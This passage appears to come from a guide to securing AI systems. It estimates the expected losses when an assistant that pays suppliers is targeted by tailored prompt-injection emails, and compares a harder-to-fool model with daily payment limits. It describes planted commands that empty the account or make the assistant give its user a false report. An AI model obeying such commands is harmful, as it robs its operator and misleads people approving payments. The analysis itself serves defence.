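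Now imagine an assistant that pays suppliers from an account holding $2 million. Suppose that attackers send it 100 tailored emails a year and 0.2% succeed, or one every five years on average. If a successful attack can empty the account, the options compare as follows:

| Defence | Successful attacks a year | Largest loss per attack | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.2 | $2 million | $400,000 |
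| Model that is ten times harder to fool | 0.02 | $2 million | $40,000 |
| Limit of $2,000 a day | 0.2 | $2,000 | $400 |
| Both | 0.02 | $2,000 | $40 |

These figures are based on somebody noticing a theft within a day. The limit also means that a person has to make the larger payments. If there are 500 of these a year and each takes $10 of staff time, the limit costs $5,000 a year, which is still far less than it saves. The operator should therefore set the limit first, and also restrict payments to saved payees and call any supplier whose bank details change.

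After that, the more robust model would save only another $360 a year on thefts. It may still be worth choosing if it costs little more, because a payment limit doesn't stop a planted command from making the assistant tell its user something false. That matters when someone relies on the assistant's report to decide whether to approve a $200,000 payment by hand.
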